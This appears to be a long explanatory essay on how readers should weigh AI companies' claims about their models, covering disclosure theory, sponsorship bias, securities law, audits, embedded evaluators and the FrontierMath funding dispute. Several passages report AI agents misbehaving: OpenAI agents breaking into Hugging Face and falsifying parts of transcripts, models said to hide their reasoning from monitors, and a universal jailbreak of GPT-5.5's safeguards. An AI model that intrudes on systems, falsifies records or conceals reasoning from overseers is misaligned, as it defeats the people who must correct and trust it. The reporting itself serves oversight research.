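Real speakers usually have some reason not to lie, such as a possible fine, the effort of falsifying records or simply a dislike of lying. Kartik (2008) added such a reason to the model in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. Almost all senders still exaggerate, but receivers expect this and aren't fooled on average. As a result, receivers also discount the claims of a sender that tells the plain truth. An AI company that reported its average run while its rivals reported their best runs would be discounted in the same way.

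In Kartik's main results, senders with weaker products reveal their quality through how much they claim, while those with the strongest products all make claims at the top of the scale. If every leading company describes its latest model as the most capable in the world, readers can use the phrase to tell those companies from weaker ones, but not to tell which of them is best. The more senders stand to lose by lying, the less they exaggerate and the more their claims reveal about quality.

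### Facts that a company can prove but may leave out

The theory is more optimistic about claims that can be verified, as many of a company's can. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as it likes but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. The buyer also concludes that a box with no label is empty. Because buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best to state the true number.

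Applied to AI, this means that if a company can prove its scores on ten well-known benchmarks but publishes only nine, readers should assume the tenth was bad. Anthropic has sometimes published the bad score. The critic who wrote for effective altruists pointed to Claude Opus 4.7, which did markedly worse than before on MRCR, a test of finding the right passage among similar ones in a long text. Anthropic said it had kept the test in for "scientific honesty" but was phasing it out because it didn't reflect how people use long texts. Even if that is true, readers who notice that a later model has no MRCR score will have some reason to think it did badly.

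The argument assumes that buyers know what the seller could have shown them. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) makes this assumption explicit in a model of a salesman who can conceal data about a product but can't falsify it. If the buyer can detect any concealment, the salesman reveals everything relevant. Milgrom noted that this condition amounts to assuming that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Outsiders can notice that a benchmark is missing, but they can't see whether a company ran a benchmark eight times and deleted seven of the results.

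Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to look at only a few pieces of data. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer, knowing this, assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item in the report. This is the best-of-eight problem with an informed reader. If a company shows three superb solutions to hard mathematics problems, such a reader infers that its other solutions are probably less good. How much less good depends on how many there are, which the buyer knows in Milgrom's model but readers of an AI company's announcement usually don't.

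Some statements sound like facts but give the buyer nothing to verify. Grossman gave the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, and asked what "best" means. The claim that a model is "far more powerful" has the same fault, even if the person making it is sincere.

### The evidence from drug trials

Nobody seems to have measured how much commercial interest inflates AI companies' reports, but medical researchers have studied the same question in their own field for decades. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane systematic review, covers 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

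| Outcome in sponsored studies, compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favoured the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favoured the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favoured the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

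A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to support a conclusion. The review rated the quality of its evidence as moderate for efficacy results and low for conclusions, although Lisa Bero, its senior author, called its evidence of bias "definitive" in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017).

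Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies did not differ from others in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report, and that they did better at blinding (keeping people unaware of who received which treatment), so the usual checklist for bias could not explain the gap. Medical Xpress listed other ways a sponsor can influence a study, such as by framing the question, analysing the data or wording the conclusions. An AI company makes similar choices when it picks a benchmark, a harness and a rival model for comparison, so a system card that documents each step properly could still favour the company.

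In the running example, a false report rate of 60% would be a far larger bias than the one in medical studies. The disinterested speaker reports 90% of the true claims, which make up 30% of all claims, and 10% of the false ones, for an overall report rate of 34%. Raising that by a factor of 1.27 gives about 43%. If all the additional reports are false, the false report rate rises from 10% to about 23%, the ratio of true to false report rates drops from 9 to about 3.9, and the reader should put the probability that a reported claim is true at 63% instead of 79%. A bias as large as the one in medical studies would be a reason to trust sponsored reports less, but they would still be worth reading.

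The comparison probably understates the problem for claims about unreleased models. A drug company usually has to plan a trial in advance and submit detailed data to a regulator before it can sell the drug. No comparable body examines an engineer's remark about an internal model. The review also compared published studies, which are prepared more carefully than posts on X. However, outsiders can rerun many benchmarks within days of a model's release, while repeating a drug trial can take years. The medical figures are therefore a better guide to scores in a system card than to rumours about the next model.

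### Reputation and release dates

Economists have also studied how the risk of losing credibility might keep a company honest. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises a model by Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler in which sellers charge more than the cost of production and keep quality high to avoid losing future profits. The same reasoning applies to honesty if customers punish false claims by going elsewhere.

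A company's claim about a model is more believable when the model is about to be released, because customers are more likely to discover any exaggeration and the company's reputation would suffer. Suppose, with invented figures, that an exaggerated claim would bring in $1 billion and discovery would cost $5 billion in lost business. The company is better off being honest if the chance of discovery is above 20%. For a model that goes on sale next month, the chance might be 90%, which makes the expected loss $4.5 billion. For a model that the company never intends to release, the chance might be 5%, and the expected loss of $250 million would be smaller than the gain.

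Grossman's general condition is that some event after the sale must reward sellers according to their true quality. For customers who pay monthly, that event comes soon, because they try the model and can cancel if its abilities were exaggerated. For someone who bought Anthropic shares on 19 November because of what they had heard about its next model, the event may come a year later or not at all, and Anthropic has already received the money. Shareholders who bought at an inflated price can sell only at whatever the shares are worth by then, so their main protection is the law.

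### What securities law punishes

Rule 10b-5, the main American rule on misleading investors, forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule applies to shares in private companies as well as listed ones. An investor who sues must show that the speaker intended to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless.

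The rule also covers half-truths, which matters because selective reporting is the easiest way to mislead. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence does not break this part of the rule, but omitting a fact does if the omission makes other statements misleading. The Court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. A company that publishes the best of eight runs as its model's score is closer to the second child. An investor would still have to convince a court that 4 points on one benchmark mattered.

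Vague optimism is much safer for the speaker. Courts dismiss legal claims based on statements too general for a reasonable investor to rely on, which lawyers call puffery. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled that JPMorgan Chase's description of its risk management as "highly disciplined" was puffery. "Noticeable improvement" and "big model smell" would probably count as puffery too. A 1995 statute also protects listed companies' predictions if they come with meaningful warnings, except in an initial public offering. But the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that even a statement of opinion in an offering document can mislead investors if the speaker doesn't hold that opinion or leaves out important facts about its basis.

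This makes Altman's situation somewhat different from Holmes's. The case against Holmes included specific false statements about what her company's devices could already do and who was using them. Altman said he was confident about something OpenAI would be able to build, and an investor would struggle to prove that he wasn't confident.

The rules are strictest for the registration statement, which a company files to sell shares to the public. Investors who bought those shares can sue the company over a material falsehood in it without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The same definite claim about a model's abilities is better evidence in that document than in an employee's post, because a falsehood there would cost the company more. This liability also gives the company's lawyers a reason to replace definite claims with vague ones.

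Penalties for false claims about AI can be small. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission a combined $400,000 over false statements about their use of AI. A large company would face much bigger claims from its shareholders. But the two advisers' false statements were about what their own systems did, and regulators could check them. When only the company has access to a model, investors may never learn that they have grounds to sue.

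### Reasons to understate

Companies also have reasons to make their models sound weaker than they are. In early September 2026, Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic, both preparing to go public, as trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. That week, Anthropic promoted its updated models partly by saying that their safeguards would interrupt users less, with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. By contrast, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, published an essay predicting that some AI agents would seek independence from human control and pay for their own computing power.

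A high score on a coding benchmark pleases customers, but a high score on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge can bring regulation or delay a release under the company's own rules. A company that wanted to avoid both could run these tests with a weak harness and little test-time compute, then truthfully report a low result. The published scores on such tests may therefore be too low. A high score deserves more weight, because reporting it goes against the company's interest.

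A company might also hide a lead so that rivals don't copy its methods or speed up their own work. Nobody appears to have documented a case at a leading AI company, though successful concealment would be hard to document. This possibility could reverse the earlier result. If companies with a real breakthrough announced it only 50% of the time, while companies without one claimed one 60% of the time, the ratio would be 0.83. An announcement would then lower the reader's estimate from 30% to 26%, and silence would raise it to 35%.

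That case depends on companies having a strong motive to keep capabilities secret, but a company about to sell shares has a strong motive to disclose them. Readers can sometimes tell from a company's audience which motive is likely to dominate. A company has reason to make its next model sound powerful when presenting to investors and manageable when testifying before a committee drafting a law.

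## The case for relying only on what outsiders can check

Supporters of the third view of insider reports try to avoid guessing at a company's motives, which outsiders can't know for certain. They separate what outsiders can check in each report from what rests on someone's word, and they believe only what passes a check. A motive to exaggerate makes a person's word less reliable, but it doesn't affect whether a proof is valid or whether a test gives the same result when an outsider repeats it.

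### Arguments and testimony

Logicians call it an *ad hominem* fallacy to reject an argument because of who makes it. A reader can judge an argument's reasons without knowing the author, but testimony rests on the speaker's knowledge and honesty, so it is fair to ask about the speaker. The philosopher Douglas Walton accepted in *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998) that a personal attack can be reasonable in settings such as the cross-examination of a witness. Alpöge's employment at Anthropic is therefore no reason to reject his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it is a good reason for caution about his remark that Claude "far outpaced" him.

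Philosophers disagree about how readily people should accept testimony. David Hume argued in 1748 that we trust witnesses because experience has taught us that their reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid thought that people naturally believe what others tell them, and that children could learn almost nothing if they didn't. Reid's default works well for a stranger giving directions, who has no reason to mislead anyone, but less well for a company selling shares. Nobody yet has the experience Hume would ask for, because nobody has kept a record of which insider reports came true.

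Alvin Goldman's "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. Goldman listed five things a novice can look at: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. These give readers little help with claims about an unreleased model. Mills's sources offered no argument that readers could examine, and colleagues who agree with them may have watched the same demonstration. Credentials show that an engineer can judge a model, but they don't show that this judgement is right. The engineer's interests usually count against the claim, and there is no track record to check.

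Goldman also observed that novices may be able to check a statement later even if they can't check it now. For example, only an expert can predict an eclipse, but anyone can check the prediction by watching the sky on the day. Similarly, outsiders can often check a claim about an AI model once the company releases the model, so a supporter of the third view can suspend judgement until then instead of calling the claim false.

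Few readers could check 17 million lines of Lean themselves, so the third view makes most sense if it lets readers accept a claim when people independent of the company can check it and would gain by exposing a mistake. W. K. Clifford argued in "The Ethics of Belief" (1877) that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Even he allowed someone who knows no chemistry to take a chemist's word about a reaction, because other chemists can test what the chemist says.

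### Splitting a launch claim

Stanford HAI, an AI research institute at Stanford University, recommends breaking a claim about an AI system into three questions: what exactly the claim is, what the developer tested, and what evidence connects the test to the claim.

The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 is a good practice case for readers. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) recounts that DeepSeek reported a score of 79.8% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. Reports also put the training cost below $6 million. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value.

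| Part of the claim | What an outsider can do | What the outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| R1 scores 79.8% on AIME 2024 | Download the model and give it the same 30 problems | That DeepSeek kept the problems, already public, out of the training data |
| R1 matches o1 | Run both models with the same harness | That the o1 on sale is the version OpenAI scored |
| Training cost less than $6 million | Check the arithmetic, and whether the total is plausible for a model of that size | The hours of chip time, which come from DeepSeek's own records |
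| R1 reasons as well as o1 | Test both models on many other kinds of problem | Little, once someone defines "reasons as well" |

The table shows that some claims in an announcement can hold up better than others when outsiders check them. R1's lead over o1 was 0.6 percentage points, or less than a fifth of one problem on a 30-problem test, so readers could see without running anything that it was too small to show that R1 was the better model. Even a perfect rerun would establish only how well R1 does on competition mathematics.

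The cost figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. DeepSeek said in the report that this left out earlier research and experiments, so anyone who took it as the full cost of developing R1 had misread it. Pardasani and Singh blame unverified benchmark claims for Nvidia's fall, but DeepSeek had published R1's weights, so anyone with enough hardware could test the score. The cost was harder for outsiders to check, and investors in a chipmaker probably cared more about it because cheaper training might mean fewer chip sales.

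### How many claims pass

Most published claims come with less material for outsiders to check than R1's score did. In the audit that Chaudhury presented at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, only 21% of claims passed. He counted only what the developer released with each claim, so a claim could fail even if an outsider with an account could test it in a week. If his 61 claims were a random sample of developers' public disclosures, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%.

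The main faults Chaudhury found differ in how hard they are to fix. A company can fix ambiguous wording in an afternoon by editing the text. It can complete the description of its test procedure by publishing the prompts, the settings and the number of attempts, though this may reveal a little about its methods. Giving outsiders access to the context of an evaluation is harder, because that context may include private test problems, internal logs or an unreleased model. Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard that addresses all three faults, but companies could adopt the easier parts immediately.

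A larger audit found a higher share of supported claims. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims from 68 model cards (developers' descriptions of their models) and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that tests models in a standard way. On a three-point scale, 38.1% of the claims were well supported and 20.1% had no real support. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% without real support. The two audits used different documents and standards, so the gap between 21% and 38% is little help in judging which is right, but both found that most claims were not well supported.

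Vague promises create the same difficulty as vague results. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks, and the median score was 18%. Many of the plans said that a company "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". A company can't break a promise like that, so even an auditor with access to every internal record couldn't tell whether the company had kept it.

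### Fixing a claim now and revealing it later

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues set out much of the agenda for making AI developers' claims verifiable. They wanted developers to make claims specific enough for evidence to count against them. Their proposals included outside audits, rewards for people who find faults, better records of how developers build their systems, and more precise measurement of the computing power developers use.

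A cryptographic commitment can help when a claim has to stay secret for a while. The company writes down its claim, adds a long random number and puts both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters. It publishes only the string. Months later it publishes the claim and the random number, and anyone can repeat the calculation to see whether the strings match. In practice nobody can work backwards from the string to the claim, or find a different claim that produces the same string. Without the random number, an outsider could uncover a score from 0.0% to 100.0% by hashing all 1,001 possible values and finding the match.

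In 1676 Robert Hooke committed to a claim without revealing it by publishing the letters "ceiiinosssttuv". Two years later he revealed that they could be rearranged to spell *ut tensio, sic vis*, his law that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. Pardasani and Singh propose a modern version for AI models that mark other models' answers. The marking model would commit to a score before being shown which model wrote the answer, so that it couldn't favour a famous name and later claim to have marked blind.

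An employee could in principle use a commitment to record a dated, specific prediction about an unreleased model without leaking it, if the employer allowed it. But a commitment proves only that a statement is old and unaltered. Someone who commits to ten independent predictions, each with a 50% chance of coming true, has a 99.9% chance of getting at least one right, and could then reveal only the successes. To prevent this, a public register would have to count every commitment and set a date by which the company must reveal them all.

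Cryptography may also help outsiders check a system that a company is already selling. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* suggests that auditors may want to confirm that a system runs the safety measures its developer describes, such as filters on its output. Even with a valid certificate, a bad filter offers no protection. *Don't Trust the Process* warns that dishonest developers could exploit loopholes in this kind of verification and gain more trust than they deserve.

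### Audits with access to secrets

Companies can't disclose other secrets at all, because doing so would help competitors or attackers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that publishing more information isn't enough. They want independent auditors to verify companies' safety and security claims using confidential material, as financial auditors do with company accounts, and then publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

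They define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, according to how much confidence an audit can support. AAL-1, the best of current practice, still depends heavily on what the company tells the auditors. At AAL-2, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. A strict supporter of the third view who relies on even a good audit today is therefore assuming that the company is not seriously deceiving its auditors.

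Audits also go out of date. The paper warns that a change to a model or its surrounding software could make a correct conclusion misleading within days or weeks, so each finding should state its assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluation groups that could gain from more auditing. That is a reason to discount their assurances about their own field, but readers can judge the argument for audits on its merits.

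### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to go further and let evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, unnamed sources said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both negotiating for strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

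Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Faculty, raised a different concern. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Anthropic will also pay for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

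On 15 October, Anthropic came closer to meeting its pledge. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, now have Anthropic hardware and office space, and roughly the same system access as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic said it can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what they cover.

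OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, collected the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
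| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; limits on publishing what employees say |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
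| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but concluded that they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The evaluators have no access to Slack, where staff talk to each other, and OpenAI limits whom they can interview. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired that autumn also see the agreements as a retreat. They have a grievance against the company, but readers don't need to trust them to see the gap between the pledge and the published terms, which provide only for short projects with an agreed scope.

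Anthropic has done better by the same test, although Anthropic itself provided the description of METR's access, and METR didn't immediately comment to Reuters. Neither company's arrangements have settled much about capability claims so far. OpenAI's four projects concern behaviour and safeguards, and none is designed to measure whether its unreleased models are "far more powerful" than those on sale.

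### Six days at OpenAI

METR had already seen how much a brief visit can reveal. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the visit and the findings.

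OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions, including their unedited written reasoning. The visit was planned for two days, but after the investigators asked how OpenAI had put the data together and pointed out gaps, the company invited them back twice and supplied a fuller set. An outsider who can only read a finished report cannot ask for the missing records.

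The investigators did not examine earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's internal investigation or its planned fixes. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their own report says the scope began on 26 June, but almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or set out to confirm its claims. According to The Decoder, METR has argued that outside experts investigating such incidents should also be able to analyse training data.

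OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version of the report had more than a hundred. The investigators said on the first page that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers have to take their word for this, though OpenAI didn't pay them. It did give them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

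Access let Wijk and colleagues check far more than the public could, but their evidence was still incomplete. They had to rely on a sample of an enormous record, and the transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI's agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined.

### The safeguards on GPT-5.5

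The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's safeguards, which were meant to stop the public from using GPT-5.5 for cyberattacks. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past the safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

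OpenAI then updated the safeguards. The Decoder reported that the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked because the version it received had a configuration issue. OpenAI released the model anyway and said its own external testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that outsiders were left with only OpenAI's word. That is true of the final safeguards, because the external testers' result reached the public through OpenAI. It isn't true of the whole launch, since the institute had independently measured the model's hacking ability and shown that an earlier version of the safeguards failed. OpenAI's claim to have fixed the fault may well be true, and nobody has suggested that it caused the configuration issue on purpose. But the phrase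 "all verified high-severity jailbreaks" leaves unclear who verified them, what counted as severe, and how hard the testers tried, and these details can't be learned from an outside check of a different version.

### Hazards, dependence and early warning

A rule of believing only what outsiders can check is hard to apply when the evidence is dangerous to publish. A full demonstration that a model can help make a biological weapon might cause harm if published, whereas Alpöge's proof did not. The usual remedy is to show the evidence to a few specialists, who report a conclusion that the public has to take on trust.

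John Hardwig argued in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that science already works like this. He cited a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. If he is right, the third view still depends on testimony. It only moves trust from a company that sells the model to other people, which is an improvement if they have less to gain from a particular answer.

Evaluators need the companies' goodwill and could lose it. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They said this worry had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stood by their conclusions. Money is a separate difficulty. In CNBC's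 *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asked who would pay for evaluators' work and how they would support themselves.

Dependence hasn't stopped evaluators from publishing criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) used non-public material to review part of an Anthropic risk report and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In October, according to METR's list of updates, a METR employee and a Redwood employee published several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. These cases are reassuring, but the public can't count the criticisms that evaluators softened or never made. *Audit Cards* (2025) warns that even a technically rigorous evaluation can mislead if someone reports it selectively. Readers of an evaluator's report therefore need to know who chose the questions,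 who paid, and who could cut the text, just as they do with a company's report.

Some of an evaluator's evidence is also insider testimony. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the non-public evidence consisted of internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with employees. An interviewer who can ask follow-up questions and compare the answers with documents can judge claims much better than someone reading a post on X, but must still partly trust the people who built the model.

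The rule's most serious drawback is that it discards early warnings. William James replied to Clifford in "The Will to Believe" (1896) that avoiding error and finding truth are different goals, and people who care only about avoiding error will miss truths. A reader who ignores everything insiders say about a model until its release will make fewer mistakes about it but have less time to prepare for it.

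How much this matters depends on what the reader has to decide. In the earlier example of a speaker with a strong commercial motive, a report raised the reader's estimate only from 30% to 39%, which is far too little to justify believing the claim. But suppose a software company could spend $1 million to fix its security flaws sooner, and would lose $3 million without those fixes if the new model is as good at hacking as insiders say. At 30%, the expected loss is $900,000, so the work isn't worth the money. At 39%, it is $1.17 million, so the company should do the work even though it still thinks the insiders are probably wrong.

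Evaluators can also use an unchecked report to decide what to check. Mills's sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. One of the claims Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that the reasoning behind attempts to subvert the company's safeguards would be detectable. If the sources are right about OpenAI's models, Apollo has a good chance of finding evidence against that claim. Under their agreement, OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

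## OpenAI's undisclosed funding of FrontierMath

Benchmark writers, like evaluators, can depend on AI companies for money. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems on which its o3 model set a record in December 2024. The public first heard of OpenAI's support on the day of the record, and learned a month later that OpenAI owned the problems and had the solutions.

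### From launch to apology

Epoch AI launched the FrontierMath benchmark on 8 November 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) presented hundreds of new math problems from more than 60 mathematicians, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. A program marks the answers, which are large numbers or complicated expressions that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing. Fields Medalist Terence Tao called the problems he saw "extremely challenging". None of the six leading models that Epoch tested solved more than 2% of the set. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that they would not end up in models' training data, and readers had no reason to suspect that an AI company had a copy.

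Epoch later added an acknowledgment of OpenAI and a closing conflict-of-interest statement to the launch page. The page is dated November 2024, so readers today could easily think Epoch had disclosed the funding from the start.

On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. Epoch updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support, but the update didn't mention who owned the problems or who had the solutions. In January 2025 a contractor who had worked on the benchmark complained on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, that contributors had not known about OpenAI's role. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised.

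Later that month Epoch AI published the main terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, which it owned, and had access to both the problems and the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or solutions to anyone else. Epoch was also finalising a set of 50 problems that OpenAI would own, but OpenAI would receive only the questions for these, not the solutions.

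Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement. Epoch asked before the November launch and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement. OpenAI therefore controlled when readers would learn a fact that made its own record less impressive. The company may have had an ordinary business reason for the delay, but for six weeks FrontierMath gained a reputation as an independent test, and OpenAI's announcement benefited from that reputation.

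Besiroglu said that Epoch and OpenAI had "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training". Critics told Epoch to get this in writing. One contributor doubted that a written version would help much, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept it. A written promise would have raised the penalty if OpenAI were caught breaking it, without making the company more likely to be caught.

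### Epoch's conflicting statements

Epoch's accounts of the arrangement didn't agree with each other on two points.

| Question | Besiroglu's first reply | What Epoch published later |
|---|---|---|
| Could Epoch have told contributors who was paying? | The contract had left Epoch unable to disclose the funding earlier | The agreement did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company sponsored the work |
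| Did a held-out set exist? | OpenAI had access to much of the material, except for a held-out set that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities" | Epoch was still finalising the set |

Both statements about the contract can be true. The contract prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI, but Epoch could have said that an AI company was paying, and Besiroglu said that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians this. The contract therefore doesn't explain why many contributors heard nothing about a corporate sponsor, and Epoch accepted the blame for that.

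The statements about the held-out set are harder to reconcile. Besiroglu wrote about the set in the present tense while Epoch was still building it, perhaps because he was describing the plan loosely. This mattered in January 2025 because people wanted to know whether o3's score was genuine, and Epoch had not finished the problems it needed to check. The misleading statement in this case came from Epoch, which was supposed to verify OpenAI's claims.

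### The contributors' complaint and Glazer's defence

Carina Hong, then a PhD student in mathematics at Stanford, said that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly to FrontierMath told her they hadn't known that OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known, according to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). Six people are at most a tenth of the contributors, and Hong may have heard from the unhappiest. But Epoch AI admitted that many contributors were unaware of the details.

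The contributors' complaint doesn't depend on whether OpenAI's score was accurate. A mathematician might be willing to write problems for a research group that measures AI for the public, but not for a company that builds it. Contributors who didn't know OpenAI was involved couldn't make that choice. Epoch promised to contact them individually, and to tell future contributors about funding and access before they start work.

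Gary Marcus was more concerned with the score. He called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and wanted the company to disclose whether it had trained on FrontierMath, directly or indirectly. OpenAI hadn't answered the same question from Fortune when Meyer wrote about the dispute. However, OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese said on social media that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all".

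Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the score partly because he thought OpenAI had no reason to lie, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. But he also said that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the held-out set it was developing. OpenAI was paying Glazer's employer, which is a reason to discount his confidence a little. His admission that Epoch couldn't confirm the most famous result on its own benchmark is easier to believe, because it was embarrassing. Even if Glazer was right about OpenAI, a company can honestly report a score that misleads people about the model it later sells.

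### How access helps without training on the answers

A company that has a benchmark's answers can benefit from them without training on them. While developing a model, it produces many versions with different settings or amounts of training, and it can score each one on FrontierMath and keep the best. This wouldn't break a promise not to train on the problems. A rival without the answers would have to ask Epoch to run each test.

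Suppose a company has eight versions of a model, whose true scores on problems of this kind follow a bell curve with an average of 25% and a standard deviation of 2 points. If chance adds the same 3-point spread as in the earlier best-of-eight example, the top version's measured score will be about 30% on average, but its true score will be only about 26.6%. Of the 5 points gained by choosing the top scorer, about 3.5 are luck and 1.6 are a real improvement.

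A held-out set would show how much of the score was luck, because the chosen version would score about 26.6% on problems that weren't used to choose it. That score would still include the real improvement, which is small here but could grow if a company repeated the process at each stage of development. So even if a model does equally well on held-out problems, its developer may have had an advantage over rivals who lacked the same feedback.

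McAleese's denial covers this use of the problems as well as training, but outsiders can't verify it. The timing gives the denial some support, because OpenAI announced o3 only six weeks after the benchmark's launch. That left little time to use the benchmark to guide the model's development, though OpenAI may have received some problems earlier. This argument doesn't apply to models that OpenAI developed in 2025 and 2026.

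### The gaps for o3 and o3-mini

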